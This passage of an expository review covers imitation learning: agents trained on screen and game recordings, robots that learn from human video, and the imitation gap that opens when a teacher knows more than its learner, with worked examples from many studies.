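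Sensors on the teacher's body leave the teacher the most freedom. Chernova and Thomaz describe a suit that recorded 35 joint movements while its wearer drummed, drew patterns and swung a tennis racket. The humanoid robot that learned from the recordings had only 30 joint movements, so somebody had to decide how to map the 35 onto the 30. Such suits are accurate, but Chernova and Thomaz think they restrict the method largely to laboratories. An ordinary camera is far cheaper, but robots that learn from human video face two difficult mappings, from the teacher's movements to the recording and from the recording to the robot's movements.

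### The same screen, mouse and keyboard

Software can make both mappings trivial, because a person at a computer acts by pressing keys and moving a mouse, and a program can send the same signals to the same applications. Alissandrakis and colleagues trace the idea to the early 1980s, when researchers began developing programming by example, in which a computer generalizes from the steps a user takes to perform a task. In 1992, Claude Sammut and colleagues logged people's actions in a flight simulator, trained a decision tree on the logs and turned the tree into an autopilot.

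Two players with the same buttons may differ in how fast they can press them and how much they can see. Such differences caused a dispute in January 2019, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II by ten games to none. Human players have to move a camera to see different parts of the map, while AlphaStar could see everything visible to its side at once. A version that had to move a camera lost an exhibition game to one of the professionals. That version had trained for less time, so the loss is weak evidence of how much the wider view had helped.

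*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), by Oriol Vinyals and colleagues, describes a final version of AlphaStar that used a camera view and was limited to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It first learned by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, then improved by playing against other versions of itself, and finally ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. Its controls still did not fully match a human player's, since it could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can.

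StarCraft stores every player's commands in its recordings. Most videos of people using computers show only the screen. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to recover the missing actions for the building game Minecraft, which they described in *Video PreTraining* (2022):

1. They paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded the screen, the keys and the mouse.
2. They used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that a player took between one frame and the next.
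3. The model labeled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet with the actions it inferred.
4. They trained a policy on the labeled videos by behavioral cloning.

The method works because inferring a past action is easier than predicting the next one. With o for the frames and a for the actions, the two models estimate

P(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T) for the inverse dynamics model, and P(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) for the policy.

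The inverse dynamics model has access to later frames, so if the view swings left, it can infer that the player moved the mouse left, whatever the reason. A policy has to predict the movement before it happens, and the movement often depends on what the player is trying to do. On recordings it had not trained on, the inverse dynamics model identified about 91 percent of key presses correctly.

The resulting policy could chop down trees and make a crafting table. After further training by reinforcement learning, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute games. Making one takes skilled players more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. The policy received less information than a human player because the researchers reduced every frame to 128 by 128 pixels and left out the sound.

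Researchers have since applied the same idea to ordinary computer work. In *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), Dunjie Lu and colleagues extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube tutorial videos. Their system detected when somebody clicked, scrolled or typed, and worked out details such as where the click landed and what the person typed. On OSWorld-Verified, a collection of several hundred tasks in real desktop applications, an agent trained only on conventional labeled examples completed 9.3 percent of the tasks. Training on the videos first raised this to 15.8 percent.

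*OpenCUA* (2025), by Xinyuan Wang and colleagues, recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard activity of consenting people as they performed about 22,600 tasks on three operating systems. The largest model trained on the recordings completed 45 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. The two results don't show that recorded actions are better than inferred ones, because the models also differed in size and in the rest of their training. Leading commercial agents have since scored much higher, but their developers publish little about how much the agents learned from recordings of people.

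Some players show a picture of their controller in the corner of their gameplay videos, with the buttons lighting up as they press them, so their actions don't have to be guessed from the effects. In *NitroGen* (2026), Loïc Magne and colleagues describe a system that read the actions from these pictures in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. After additional training on games it had not seen before, the resulting model had a success rate up to 52 percent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained from scratch on the same additional data. The controller makes this transfer possible because players use the same sticks and buttons in different games, even if the buttons do different things.

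### What a screen recording leaves out

Suppose people buy train tickets on a website, and half choose Tuesday and half Thursday because of plans they made elsewhere. The screens are identical until they choose. Behavioral cloning can do no better than give each day a probability of 0.5, even with more recordings of the same kind. This is a simple case of an imitation gap. An instruction solves the problem if the user includes the day, as in "book me a ticket for Thursday."

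People also copy information from places that the recording doesn't cover. For example, many websites send a six-digit code to the user's phone, but the recording shows only an empty box, a pause and then six digits. A policy trained on thousands of such recordings can learn that six digits belong in the box, but not that they come from a phone. It may therefore make up six digits, which have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Giving the policy access to the phone's messages would not be enough, because nothing in the recordings connects the messages with the box.

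Even when everything relevant is on the screen, the recording doesn't show which part the person used. Wang and colleagues found that screens and actions alone were poor training material, so they had a language model write out reasoning for every step, including reflection on mistakes. The agents improved considerably, but the language model had to reconstruct this reasoning from the screens and actions. If somebody booked the Thursday train to get to a wedding, and Thursday also happened to be cheaper, the model would probably write that the user wanted to save money.

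## Learning from a body the learner does not have

If the robot's owner clears the table by hand while wearing a camera, the owner never issues any gripper commands. Researchers therefore can't recover them from the video the way they recovered the missing key presses from Minecraft videos. The robot can learn from the video only if something the owner did corresponds to something the robot can do.

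Such videos are attractive because they are plentiful. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) estimate that public recordings of remote-controlled robots total about 20,000 hours, while a single collection of video from cameras worn by factory workers holds more than 100,000. Human video also contains more activity per hour. They counted about 45,000 action sequences in 100 hours of human video but only 8,000 in the same amount of robot recordings, because robot arms move slowly and often stand idle. But data that are easy to collect in bulk tend to fit a robot less directly, as Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*.

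Researchers have four main ways to use the videos, and each relies on a different correspondence between person and robot.

### Converting the hand's motion

Retargeting means estimating how a person's hand moved and calculating a robot movement to match. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, did this for 20,854 hours of first-person video:

1. Software estimates how the camera moved and where 21 points on the hand were.
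2. It combines the two to find how the wrist moved through the room. If the hand shifts 10 centimeters to the right in the camera's view while the head moves 4 centimeters to the left, the wrist has really moved 6 centimeters to the right.
3. For the fingers, it searches for the angles of a 22-joint robot hand that best match the points without exceeding the limits of the joints.

The result looks like a recording of somebody steering the robot, so behavioral cloning can use it. The method assumes that the human's wrist and finger joints correspond to the robot's. It matches movements without accounting for what happens to the object, so it is a form of mimicry in Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's sense.

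The choice of what to match affects the result. When Zheng and colleagues converted only the wrist's motion, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Matching fingertip positions worked better on some tasks, but small errors could produce implausible hand poses.

Even after a perfect conversion, the video still shows a human hand where the robot's camera will show a gripper. *DexStitch* (2026) describes a method that removes the person from each frame and paints in the robot. The method also estimates which fingers are touching the object, and uses that estimate to adjust the robot's hand and determine which fingers the object should hide.

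Zheng and colleagues tested their models on a humanoid robot that rolled up shirts, sorted cards, picked up fruit with tongs, unscrewed bottles and moved liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 after training on 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 after 20,000 hours. Every model trained on the same robot data, with 100 demonstrations of each task except shirt rolling, which had 20.

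The error in predicting human hand movements on new videos fell steadily:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but D presumably counts thousands of hours, because otherwise the error would become negative beyond about 3,000 hours. On that reading, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. Every doubling of the data lowers it by 0.002, so each reduction of that size requires twice as much additional video as the last.

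In another test, the model first trained on a smaller set of recordings, 50 hours from people and 4 from the robot, in which both did similar tasks in matching scenes. It then learned new tasks from 100 human demonstrations and one robot demonstration. It scored 0.88 on folding a shirt and 0.55 on unscrewing water bottles, where it had that many demonstrations for each of three bottles. Models that skipped either the large video collection or the matched recordings failed.

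### Points that a hand and a robot share

A robot can also learn from video without copying joint angles, if the policy describes the human hand and the robot hand by the same few points in space. *Dexterous Point Policy* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses six points, one at the wrist and one at each fingertip, and represents each relevant object by 128 points on its surface. The policy takes in all these points and predicts where the six hand points should go next. When the robot runs the policy, a standard calculation called inverse kinematics finds joint angles that bring the robot's wrist and fingertips to the predicted positions.

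This assumes that fingertips in the same places have the same effect on an object, which fails when force matters. Once a hand has closed on a bottle, the points stop moving, however hard the person squeezes. Kim and colleagues therefore had people mark which fingertips were touching the object in each frame, which took about ten seconds per demonstration. The policy learned to predict contact, and when it predicted contact, the robot closed its fingers a little further than the points required. This is much like setting a robot arm's target below the surface of a table to make the arm press on it.

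The policy trained first on about 240 hours of general human video, then on 100 human demonstrations for each of five objects to pick up and each of three other tasks. It trained on no robot demonstrations. A two-armed robot with five-fingered hands succeeded in 75.0 percent of trials, with 24 trials per task. It picked up and placed a bottle 95.8 percent of the time but operated a spray bottle only 41.7 percent of the time. Most failures came from poor aim or too little force. In pick-and-place trials, it succeeded 76.7 percent of the time with objects it had not trained on, compared with 81.7 percent for familiar ones.

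Two earlier methods, trained on the same human demonstrations, scored 3.7 and 1.0 percent. Kim and colleagues attribute the whole 71.3-point gap between their policy and the better of the two to contact prediction. This overstates its effect, because the earlier method also lacked the general video training and predicted a whole stretch of movement at once instead of step by step. Removing only the step-by-step prediction from their policy lowered pick-and-place success from 81.7 to 37.5 percent.

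A two-fingered gripper differs from a human hand. *ART* (2026) reports that a gripper relying directly on predictions of where a human hand would touch an object succeeded in only 58.3 percent of trials. Methods that combined those predictions with robot data did much better.

### Codes for what changed

Hand tracking fails when fingers disappear behind an object or leave the picture. Latent actions avoid it altogether. A latent action is a code that a network develops for the change between one video frame and the next. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LAPT-Scale*, trained two networks together on 23,300 hours of first-person video. With x for the frames and z for the code:

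zₜ = E(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

predicted xₜ₊₁ = D(xₜ, zₜ)

The encoder E turns two neighboring frames into a short code, for example 32 numbers. The decoder D is trained to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and the code. The code is far too small to hold a whole picture, and the decoder already has the first frame, so training favors codes that describe what changed. A moving hand fills only a small part of the picture, so Xiang and colleagues also penalized the decoder for errors in the scene's motion.

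The codes then take the place of the missing actions:

1. A policy learns to predict the codes from the current image and an instruction.
2. It switches to predicting real commands, using 250 hours of recordings from the robot it will control.
3. It trains on demonstrations of particular tasks.

The encoder resembles the inverse dynamics model from Minecraft, but its training data contains no true actions. The approach assumes that actions correspond if they change the picture in similar ways. To test whether the codes describe motion, Xiang and colleagues took a code from one video and applied it to a frame from another. The predicted motion changed while the scene stayed largely the same.

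On a real robot, the average success rate over three tasks was 55.0 percent without human video. It rose to 63.3 percent with 1,000 hours of video, 80.0 percent with 3,000 and 85.0 percent with 5,000. The robot data was the same in every case, and extra robot training did not help the model trained without human video. Each figure comes from 60 trials, so the difference between 80 and 85 percent is three successes.

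Xiang and colleagues also trained policies on estimates of hand motion from the same videos. The success rate rose with up to 3,000 hours of video but fell to 55.0 percent at 5,000 hours, no better than without human video. This seems to conflict with the steady gains in *EgoScale*. Tracking errors may explain the difference, since *EgoScale* included 829 hours of accurately tracked hand motion, but the two studies also used different robots, videos and tasks.

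Latent actions also have a weakness, since the whole picture changes when the owner turns to look at the door, even if neither hand has moved. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when camera movement dominates the video or objects hide the hands. They also say the codes are not guaranteed to correspond to motions the robot can control independently, so training on the target robot is still necessary.

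### Treating a person as another robot

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained one model on both human and robot recordings. They started from π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model already trained on data from many robots. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists, and software converted their hand movements into the format used for gripper movements. This method still assumes that a moving palm corresponds to a moving gripper, but the model learns the other correspondences from the data. The researchers found it hard to estimate how far a hand was open, so the model learned from robot data alone when to open and close the gripper.

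In each of four tests, only the human recordings covered some part of the task:

| Task | What only people had demonstrated | Hours of human data | Score without human data | Score with human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The task in an unfamiliar home | 3 | 32 | 71 |
| Tidying a dresser | The task in an unfamiliar home | 3 | 25 | 50 |
| Clearing a table | New kinds of objects | 3 | 53 | 63 |
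| Packing eggs | Sorting them by color | 5 | 57 | 78 |

The two models in each row learned from the same robot data. The egg task is the most interesting for the grounding problem. Robots had demonstrated how to put eggs in a carton, but without the human recordings the model distributed them among the cartons at random. In those recordings, people sorted the eggs by color. With both kinds of data, the model learned how to grip the eggs from robots and learned from people to choose the carton by color.

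Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models pretrained on less varied robot data. The human recordings did not help models that had no robot pretraining, or only a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks. They clearly helped models with three quarters or more, and recordings from other kinds of robots increased the benefit further. The model's internal activity for human and robot images also began to overlap as pretraining became more varied. The researchers think this overlap makes the transfer possible, but the experiment shows only that overlap and transfer increase together.

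*EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) described human and robot movements in the same words. Software turned each second of movement into a phrase such as "move forward 5 cm" or "close gripper", and some recordings also included a written explanation of why the movement suited the situation. The phrases match people and robots by their intended motions, though their joint commands may differ completely. The model learned to predict the text during training but did not need to write any while controlling a robot.

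Zha and colleagues tested it on a two-armed robot whose arms and cameras were arranged differently from any in the training data. On average it got 80.1 percent of the way through five tasks, including folding pants and passing an object between hands. Models that encoded the movements in other ways got about 35 percent of the way at best. They had trained on the same human and robot data, so the comparison is evidence for describing motion in words but doesn't show whether adding human video helps.

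### What improves with more video

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) is the most careful test of what additional human video teaches. The researchers kept the robot data and the total amount of training fixed and varied the pool of human recordings from 1 to 100 percent of about 1,850 hours, so a larger pool meant more varied examples, not more training. They tested two kinds of model, one that predicts only actions and one that also predicts future video.

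The models' errors in predicting where a real robot's wrist would move were 20.2 and 18.8 percent lower with the full pool than with 1 percent of it. Predictions of how the wrist would turn and where the fingertips would go did not improve consistently. Yuan and colleagues suspect that tracking errors obscure such small movements, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments to keep hold of an object.

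Success at simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent for one model and from 39.6 to 45.4 percent for the other. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so the increases amount to 13 and 14 more successes, and either increase alone could easily be due to chance. The much larger gains in *EgoScale* came from over ten times as much human video and a different way of representing the fingers, so both results can be right.

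Ma and colleagues asked whether human video could replace robot recordings in the first, general stage of training. They trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On familiar tasks, the two predicted robot actions about equally well. On unfamiliar tasks, the model trained on human video had about 20 percent lower error, and additional robot recordings did not consistently improve the other model.

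Their trials on a real robot are weaker evidence than the abstract suggests. The model trained on human video succeeded in 92.5 percent of trials with familiar objects and 90.0 percent with new ones, while the baseline succeeded in 40.0 and 0 percent. But the baseline had trained on neither human video nor robot recordings in the first stage, so these trials did not compare human video with robot recordings. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, compares the two by task success, but only in simulation. Training on human video led to higher success at every amount of data from 500 to 5,000 hours.

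These comparisons used equal hours of human video and robot data, but the human videos covered far more homes, objects and activities. The results are good evidence that varied data from a different body can be more useful to a robot than repetitive data from its own. Equally varied robot data might work even better, but nobody has 5,000 hours of it to test this.

### Where small errors matter

A hand tracker that is off by a centimeter does little harm while the robot reaches toward a coffee machine, but the same error ruins the attempt when the robot has to push a coffee pod into its holder. Jia, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DUO Policy*, express this as a condition. Human data are useful in a situation s if

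|η(s)| < ε(s),

where η is the error in the converted movement and ε is the largest error with which the robot can still succeed. Where the condition fails, the human data mislead the robot.

More video does not necessarily help. Random tracking errors tend to cancel out over many recordings, but if the conversion always places the gripper a centimeter too far to the left, a policy trained on a million recordings will learn the same error.

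Jia and colleagues trained two policies. One learned from human video and handled the large movements, while the other learned from robot data and took over for the precise ones. To collect the robot data, a person watched the first policy run and took control whenever it was about to fail. These interventions also taught the system when to switch. The researchers compared it on a real robot arm with a policy trained on human and robot data together, and with one trained on robot data alone:

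| Task | Two policies with a switch | One policy, human and robot data | One policy, robot data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a desk | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Sorting bags of candy | 72 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
| Making coffee from a pod | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Adding human data to a single policy helped with the candy bags, which lay in many positions, but left the policy unable to tidy the desk. Each method had the same total collection time, so those that used human data had less robot data. For the candy task, the two-policy system used 10 minutes of human demonstrations and 30 minutes of robot data.

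An experiment on a simulated coffee task used demonstrations from another robot arm, with added position errors of up to 2 centimeters, as a stand-in for human video. The policy trained on this imprecise data never succeeded on its own.

Force is a separate difficulty because a camera does not record it. *ForceBand* (2026) describes a system that estimates fingertip forces from the electrical activity of the demonstrator's muscles. The robot then learns how hard to press as well as where to move. This adds information to new demonstrations, but it can't recover the forces in existing videos.

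### Scale or engineering

Most of the successes with human video also relied on a good deal of robot data:

| Study | Human video | Robot data | Did the main comparison hold robot data constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours across four tasks | Large collection from many robots, plus recordings of similar tasks | Yes, with and without human video |
| Zheng and colleagues | 20,854 hours | 20 to 100 demonstrations per task | Yes, as human video increased |
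| Yuan and colleagues | Up to 1,850 hours | About 270 hours, plus about 80 hours of simulated demonstrations | Yes, as human video increased |
| Xiang and colleagues | Up to 5,000 hours, plus more to train the codes | 250 hours, plus demonstrations of each task | Yes, as human video increased |
| Ma and colleagues | 5,000 hours | 1,500 demonstrations | Only in the second stage of training |
| Kim and colleagues | 240 hours, plus 800 demonstrations | No demonstrations | Yes, no method used any |
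| Jia and colleagues | 10 minutes for candy sorting | 30 minutes for candy sorting | No, only total collection time |

Some researchers conclude that scale will close the embodiment gap. Kareer and colleagues expect transfer to keep improving as robot pretraining becomes more varied, and suggest that a large enough model may not need special methods for human data. Zheng and colleagues think that robots with more humanlike bodies might eventually perform new tasks without any demonstrations of their own.

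Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, emphasize the work that each robot still requires. Somebody has to connect the model's output to the robot's controls, calibrate it, get contact and force right, and make sure the robot can stop safely and recover from mistakes. The same command to move a gripper 3 centimeters may have different effects on two robots if their grippers touch the object differently. They point out that success rates are a poor measure of how much of this work a team had to do. Of the 21 groups of methods they surveyed, none had safety and recovery as its main remaining problem. They take this as a sign that researchers have not yet made safety and recovery a central goal, not that these problems have been solved.

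The results in the table fit this second view better so far. Kareer and colleagues scaled up robot data, so their study shows that a model with a lot of robot experience can learn from people, not that human video makes robot experience unnecessary. Kim and colleagues used no robot demonstrations, but they needed a geometric model of the robot's hand and a rule for how far to close its fingers after contact.

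Scale has still changed what a robot needs to learn from its own data. It can now learn from people where bowls go, which objects belong together and roughly how to reach for them. Its own data matter most for the last centimeter of the reach and the strength of the grip.

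## When the demonstrator sees what the learner cannot

A robot may grip bowls as well as its owner does and still clear away a guest's soup too early, because it lacks the owner's knowledge that the guest meant to finish it.

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied this problem using computer programs as teachers. The teacher can read the full map of a simulated world, while the student has a narrower view. The "imitation gap" is their term for the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy the student learns by copying it. The same mathematics applies to a human teacher who knows something that no sensor recorded.

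### Learning the teacher's average

Suppose 100 recordings show a table with a half-finished bowl of soup. In 25 of them the owner leaves the bowl because somebody is coming back, and in the other 75 the owner clears it. The images are the same in both cases. Let q be the probability that the robot's policy gives to leaving the bowl. The usual logarithmic penalty of behavioral cloning then averages

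−0.25 · ln(q) − 0.75 · ln(1 − q).

This comes to 0.69 if q is 0.5 and 0.65 if q is 0.1. It is lowest, at 0.56, when q is 0.25, so the best clone leaves the soup a quarter of the time, at random. It does what the owner would have done in only 62.5 percent of cases. A robot that always clears the bowl would match the owner in 75 percent of cases, but it would take the soup from every guest who is coming back.

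Weihs and colleagues proved the general result, which they call policy averaging. If f(s) is what the student observes in situation s, the best copy is

π(o) = average of π_teacher(s) over all situations s in which f(s) = o,

where each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs in training. The proof assumes that the student can represent any policy that depends only on its own observations, so a larger network would not change the result.

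More recordings would not help either. In *Look Before You LEAP*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the mismatch between teacher and student into the mismatch between the teacher and the average, and that between the average and the student. Training can reduce only the second. In the soup example, training can reduce the mismatch by 0.13 for a policy with q at 0.5, but the other 0.56 will remain until the robot can observe something that distinguishes the two situations.

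### Four doors

An average of good actions can be a bad action. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call poisoned doors. Each round randomly places a reward of 2 behind one of doors 2, 3 and 4, and a penalty of 2 behind each of the other two. Door 1 always gives a reward of 1, but it opens only with a fixed ten-digit code.

| Player | Choice | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher who knows where the reward is | The right door | 2 |
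| Player who knows the code but not where the reward is | Door 1 | 1 |
| Perfect imitator of the teacher | Door 2, 3 or 4 at random | (2 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −2/3 |

The informed teacher has no reason to choose door 1, so it chooses each of the other three doors a third of the time. The imitator learns to do the same and never learns to choose door 1. The uninformed player shows that a student could do quite well without the teacher's knowledge, but only by acting in a way the teacher never does.

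The imitators that Weihs and colleagues trained on this game earned −0.59 on average, close to the predicted −0.67. Training first by imitation and then by trial and error raised the result only to −0.17. Each digit of the code has three possible values, so there are 59,049 codes to try, and a student that has learned to go straight to the other doors rarely tries any.

### A teacher who never has to search

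In another example, called the lighthouse, a student stands in the middle of a corridor. The goal is equally likely to be at either end, and the student can see only a short way. A sensible student walks toward one end and turns around if the goal isn't there. The informed teacher walks straight to the goal, so it never explores or turns around.

Until the student can see one of the ends, the teacher's advice is "left" half the time and "right" the other half, so a student who imitates the teacher as closely as possible chooses each step at random. Suppose the ends are four squares from the start and the student can see one square ahead. The teacher needs 4 steps, and a student who searches sensibly needs 7 on average. The imitator takes an average of 9 steps to come within sight of an end, and 13 in total. If the ends are 20 squares away, the teacher needs 20 steps, the searcher averages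 39 and the imitator averages 381.

This calculation favors the imitator because it assumes that the teacher gives advice for every square, including the empty end of the corridor, where the teacher would never go.

Dai and colleagues found something similar in models that answer questions about pictures. Developers had trained these models, called students, to match the answers of a teacher, often a copy of the same model, that received an enlarged view of the relevant part of the picture. That part took up 68 percent of what the teacher received and about 1 percent of what the student received. The base model used its zoom tool on every question, while four published students used it on 7 to 59 percent. The students also agreed with false statements about the pictures 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the base model did. They had learned the teacher's confident way of answering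 without being shown how to look for the evidence.

### Why a better-informed expert can be a worse teacher

These examples suggest that a student may learn more from a teacher who knows less. Weihs and colleagues tested this with a two-dimensional lighthouse, a square grid with a reward in one randomly chosen corner. They gave teachers and students different fields of view, and each teacher behaved as well as possible given its view. For each combination of views, they trained a student by behavioral cloning 25 times and measured how many steps it needed to reach the reward in 200 games.

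When the teacher's field of view was the same size as the student's, students were nearly as fast as that view allowed. When the teacher could see even slightly further, students were much slower. The experiment therefore supports choosing a teacher whose view is close to the student's, although the largest differences in view did not always produce the slowest students, perhaps because the situations a student trains on change as it learns.

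Meher, He and colleagues (2026), in *Racing the Clock*, found the same pattern in a more realistic task. A simulated robot had a fixed number of steps to find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as it could in a home it had never visited. The students received only color video and an instruction that included the number of steps left. One teacher had the location of every object. Another had to enter a room to find out what was in it, but could use data from other homes to estimate which rooms were worth searching. A third explored systematically without such estimates.

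| Teacher | Found by teacher in 400 steps | Found by its student | Found by teacher in 2,000 steps | Found by its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows where every object is | 99.8% | 45.0% | 100.0% | 65.5% |
| Estimates what unseen rooms contain | 91.6% | 58.0% | 98.0% | 72.7% |
| Explores without estimates | 52.1% | 44.5% | 93.8% | 68.5% |

The best-informed teacher was the best at the task, but the second teacher trained a better student. Each student's score is uncertain by about plus or minus 7 points, so the 13-point difference at 400 steps is better evidence than the smaller one at 2,000. The teachers also differed in how they planned and moved, and Meher and colleagues accept that the information may not explain the whole difference. At 400 steps, the third teacher had the least information, performed worst and trained a student no better than the first teacher's, so having less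 information is not enough to make a good teacher.

Researchers who build their own teachers can choose what information the teacher receives. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), for example, describes a method that automatically hides from the teacher whatever the student can't observe. It is usually too late to do this with recordings of people, because the demonstrators have already acted on what they could see.

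### The tail light ahead

Some researchers film highways from drones to collect examples of human driving. The recordings contain the position and speed of every car, but not the tail lights, which drivers watch closely. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) use this case in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* to ask when a learner with different information can match a demonstrator's results.

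In their simplest example, every quantity is 0 or 1. Z stands for what the drone records about speeds and positions, L for the tail light of the car in front, X for the driver's action, and Y for how well things turn out. All four combinations of Z and L are equally likely. The right action is 1 if Z and L are equal and 0 if they differ, and the driver always takes it:

| Z | L | Driver's action | Result if X = 0 | Result if X = 1 |
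|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The driver scores 1 every time. The drone's recordings lack the second column, so for either value of Z the driver seems to choose 0 and 1 equally often. A clone that reproduces these proportions perfectly is right half the time, so it scores 0.5 on average.

Unlike the student facing four doors, this clone has no better policy available. For every value of Z, each action is right in exactly half of the cases, so no rule based on Z alone can score more than 0.5. Unlimited recordings of a flawless driver would not raise that limit.

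### A condition for successful imitation

A hidden influence is not always harmful. Suppose the owner puts bowls on the left or right side of the basket depending on which song is on the radio. The robot can't hear the radio, so it learns to use each side half the time, which is just as good. The guest's plans are different because they affect both what the owner does and whether it is the right thing to do.

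Zhang and colleagues make this distinction precise with causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. They call an expert's performance imitable if the learner can work out, from the recordings alone, a policy that produces the same distribution of results as the expert in every environment that fits the graph. This is possible if and only if a condition called the π-backdoor criterion holds. The learner must be able to find a set C of variables such that

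- the learner observes everything in C before acting, and
- X and Y are independent given C in the graph without the arrows that leave X.

In symbols, the second part is (Y ⊥ X | C) in G with X's outgoing arrows removed. Removing those arrows removes the action's effects. If the action still carries information about the result once C is known, the expert must have been responding to something relevant that C doesn't cover. Otherwise, the learner can take each action as often as the expert does for each value c of C, using the policy π(x | c) = P(x | c).

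The highway example fails the test. Its graph has these arrows:

Z → L, Z → X, L → X, Z → Y, L → Y, X → Y

After we remove X → Y, the action and the result are still connected through the light, by the route X ← L → Y. The learner could block this route only by observing L, which the drone doesn't record.

Now suppose that drivers react to the light but that it makes no difference to the result:

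Z → L, Z → X, L → X, Z → Y, X → Y

After we remove X → Y, the remaining routes are X ← Z → Y and X ← L ← Z → Y. Both pass through Z, which the drone records, so C can consist of Z alone and cloning works.

If a graph fails the test, imitation is not guaranteed to be possible, but it may still be possible with particular probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the graph fails the test and the expert succeeds 82 percent of the time. The learner can still calculate from the recordings that always choosing X = 0 succeeds equally often.

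### Inputs that make a clone worse

Giving the learner every available input to make up for missing information can make its imitation worse. Zhang and colleagues modified the highway data so that the learner could also observe whether a car on the left was braking. That car responded to both the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affected the result. The human driver responded to the light but not to the weather. A clone that bases its actions on the left car's braking therefore responds indirectly to the weather, which the driver did not do.

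A clone that ignored the car on the left produced a distribution of results 0.002 away from the driver's, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, while one that used it was 0.294 away. The π-backdoor criterion picks out the better set of inputs, because it allows the speed of the car in front as an input but not the braking of the car on the left.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extended the condition to tasks with several decisions. In one example, a driver reacts to car horns, which a self-driving car without a microphone can't hear. If the horns depend only on what the surrounding cars are doing, and cameras cover the front, back and sides, the learner can work out from the images what the driver would have heard and score a perfect 1. Without the side cameras, it scores 0.5. So the learner doesn't need the teacher's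 senses if its own supply the same information. With several decisions, a later action can also sometimes make up for an earlier one that the learner couldn't copy.

Checking the condition for every step becomes impractical in long tasks. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simplified it so that each decision involves only a short stretch of the recent past. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in changing wind. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, but the learner had only a compass that the wind disturbed. In the recordings, the compass reading was correlated with the expert's turns because the wind affected both. Learners that used the compass steered into walls when the wind changed. The new methods left the compass out and reached about 90 percent of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored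 causes almost never succeeded across the tests.

All these methods need someone to supply the causal graph, at least in outline. In the experiments, the researchers knew the graph because they had built the environments. The owner of a kitchen robot would have to realize that guests' plans matter before drawing an arrow for them in the graph.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A student that learned from recordings of the lighthouse teacher and remembers its own steps can go wrong in another way. In the recordings, every walk that starts to the right continues to the right, because the goal is there. The student has to pick its first step at random. Once it has stepped right, its model of the recordings assigns probability 1 to the goal being on the right.

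In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion. In their simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model can predict these games very well after training on many of them, even if it is never told where the prize is. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of one half. After the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

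Then the model plays by itself. It picks box 1 at random and updates in the same way:

P(prize in 1 | box 1 opened) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or in box 2. But the expert did not choose this time, so the choice contains no information about the prize. The correct calculation leaves these probabilities out:

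P(prize in 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½

The word "do" marks an action that the model chose itself, without knowing what the expert knows. The model can learn from the effects of that action, such as what it finds in the box, but not from the fact that it took the action.

When the model acts repeatedly, the error can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues describe a game with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. Suppose a model that copies this expert happens to start with machine 3 and wins nothing:

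1. At the start, the probability that machine 3 is the best is 20 percent.
2. The model treats its own choice as if it were the expert's, which raises the probability to 60 percent.
3. The loss lowers it to 33 percent.
4. Without the mistake in step 2, the loss would have lowered it from 20 percent to 8 percent.

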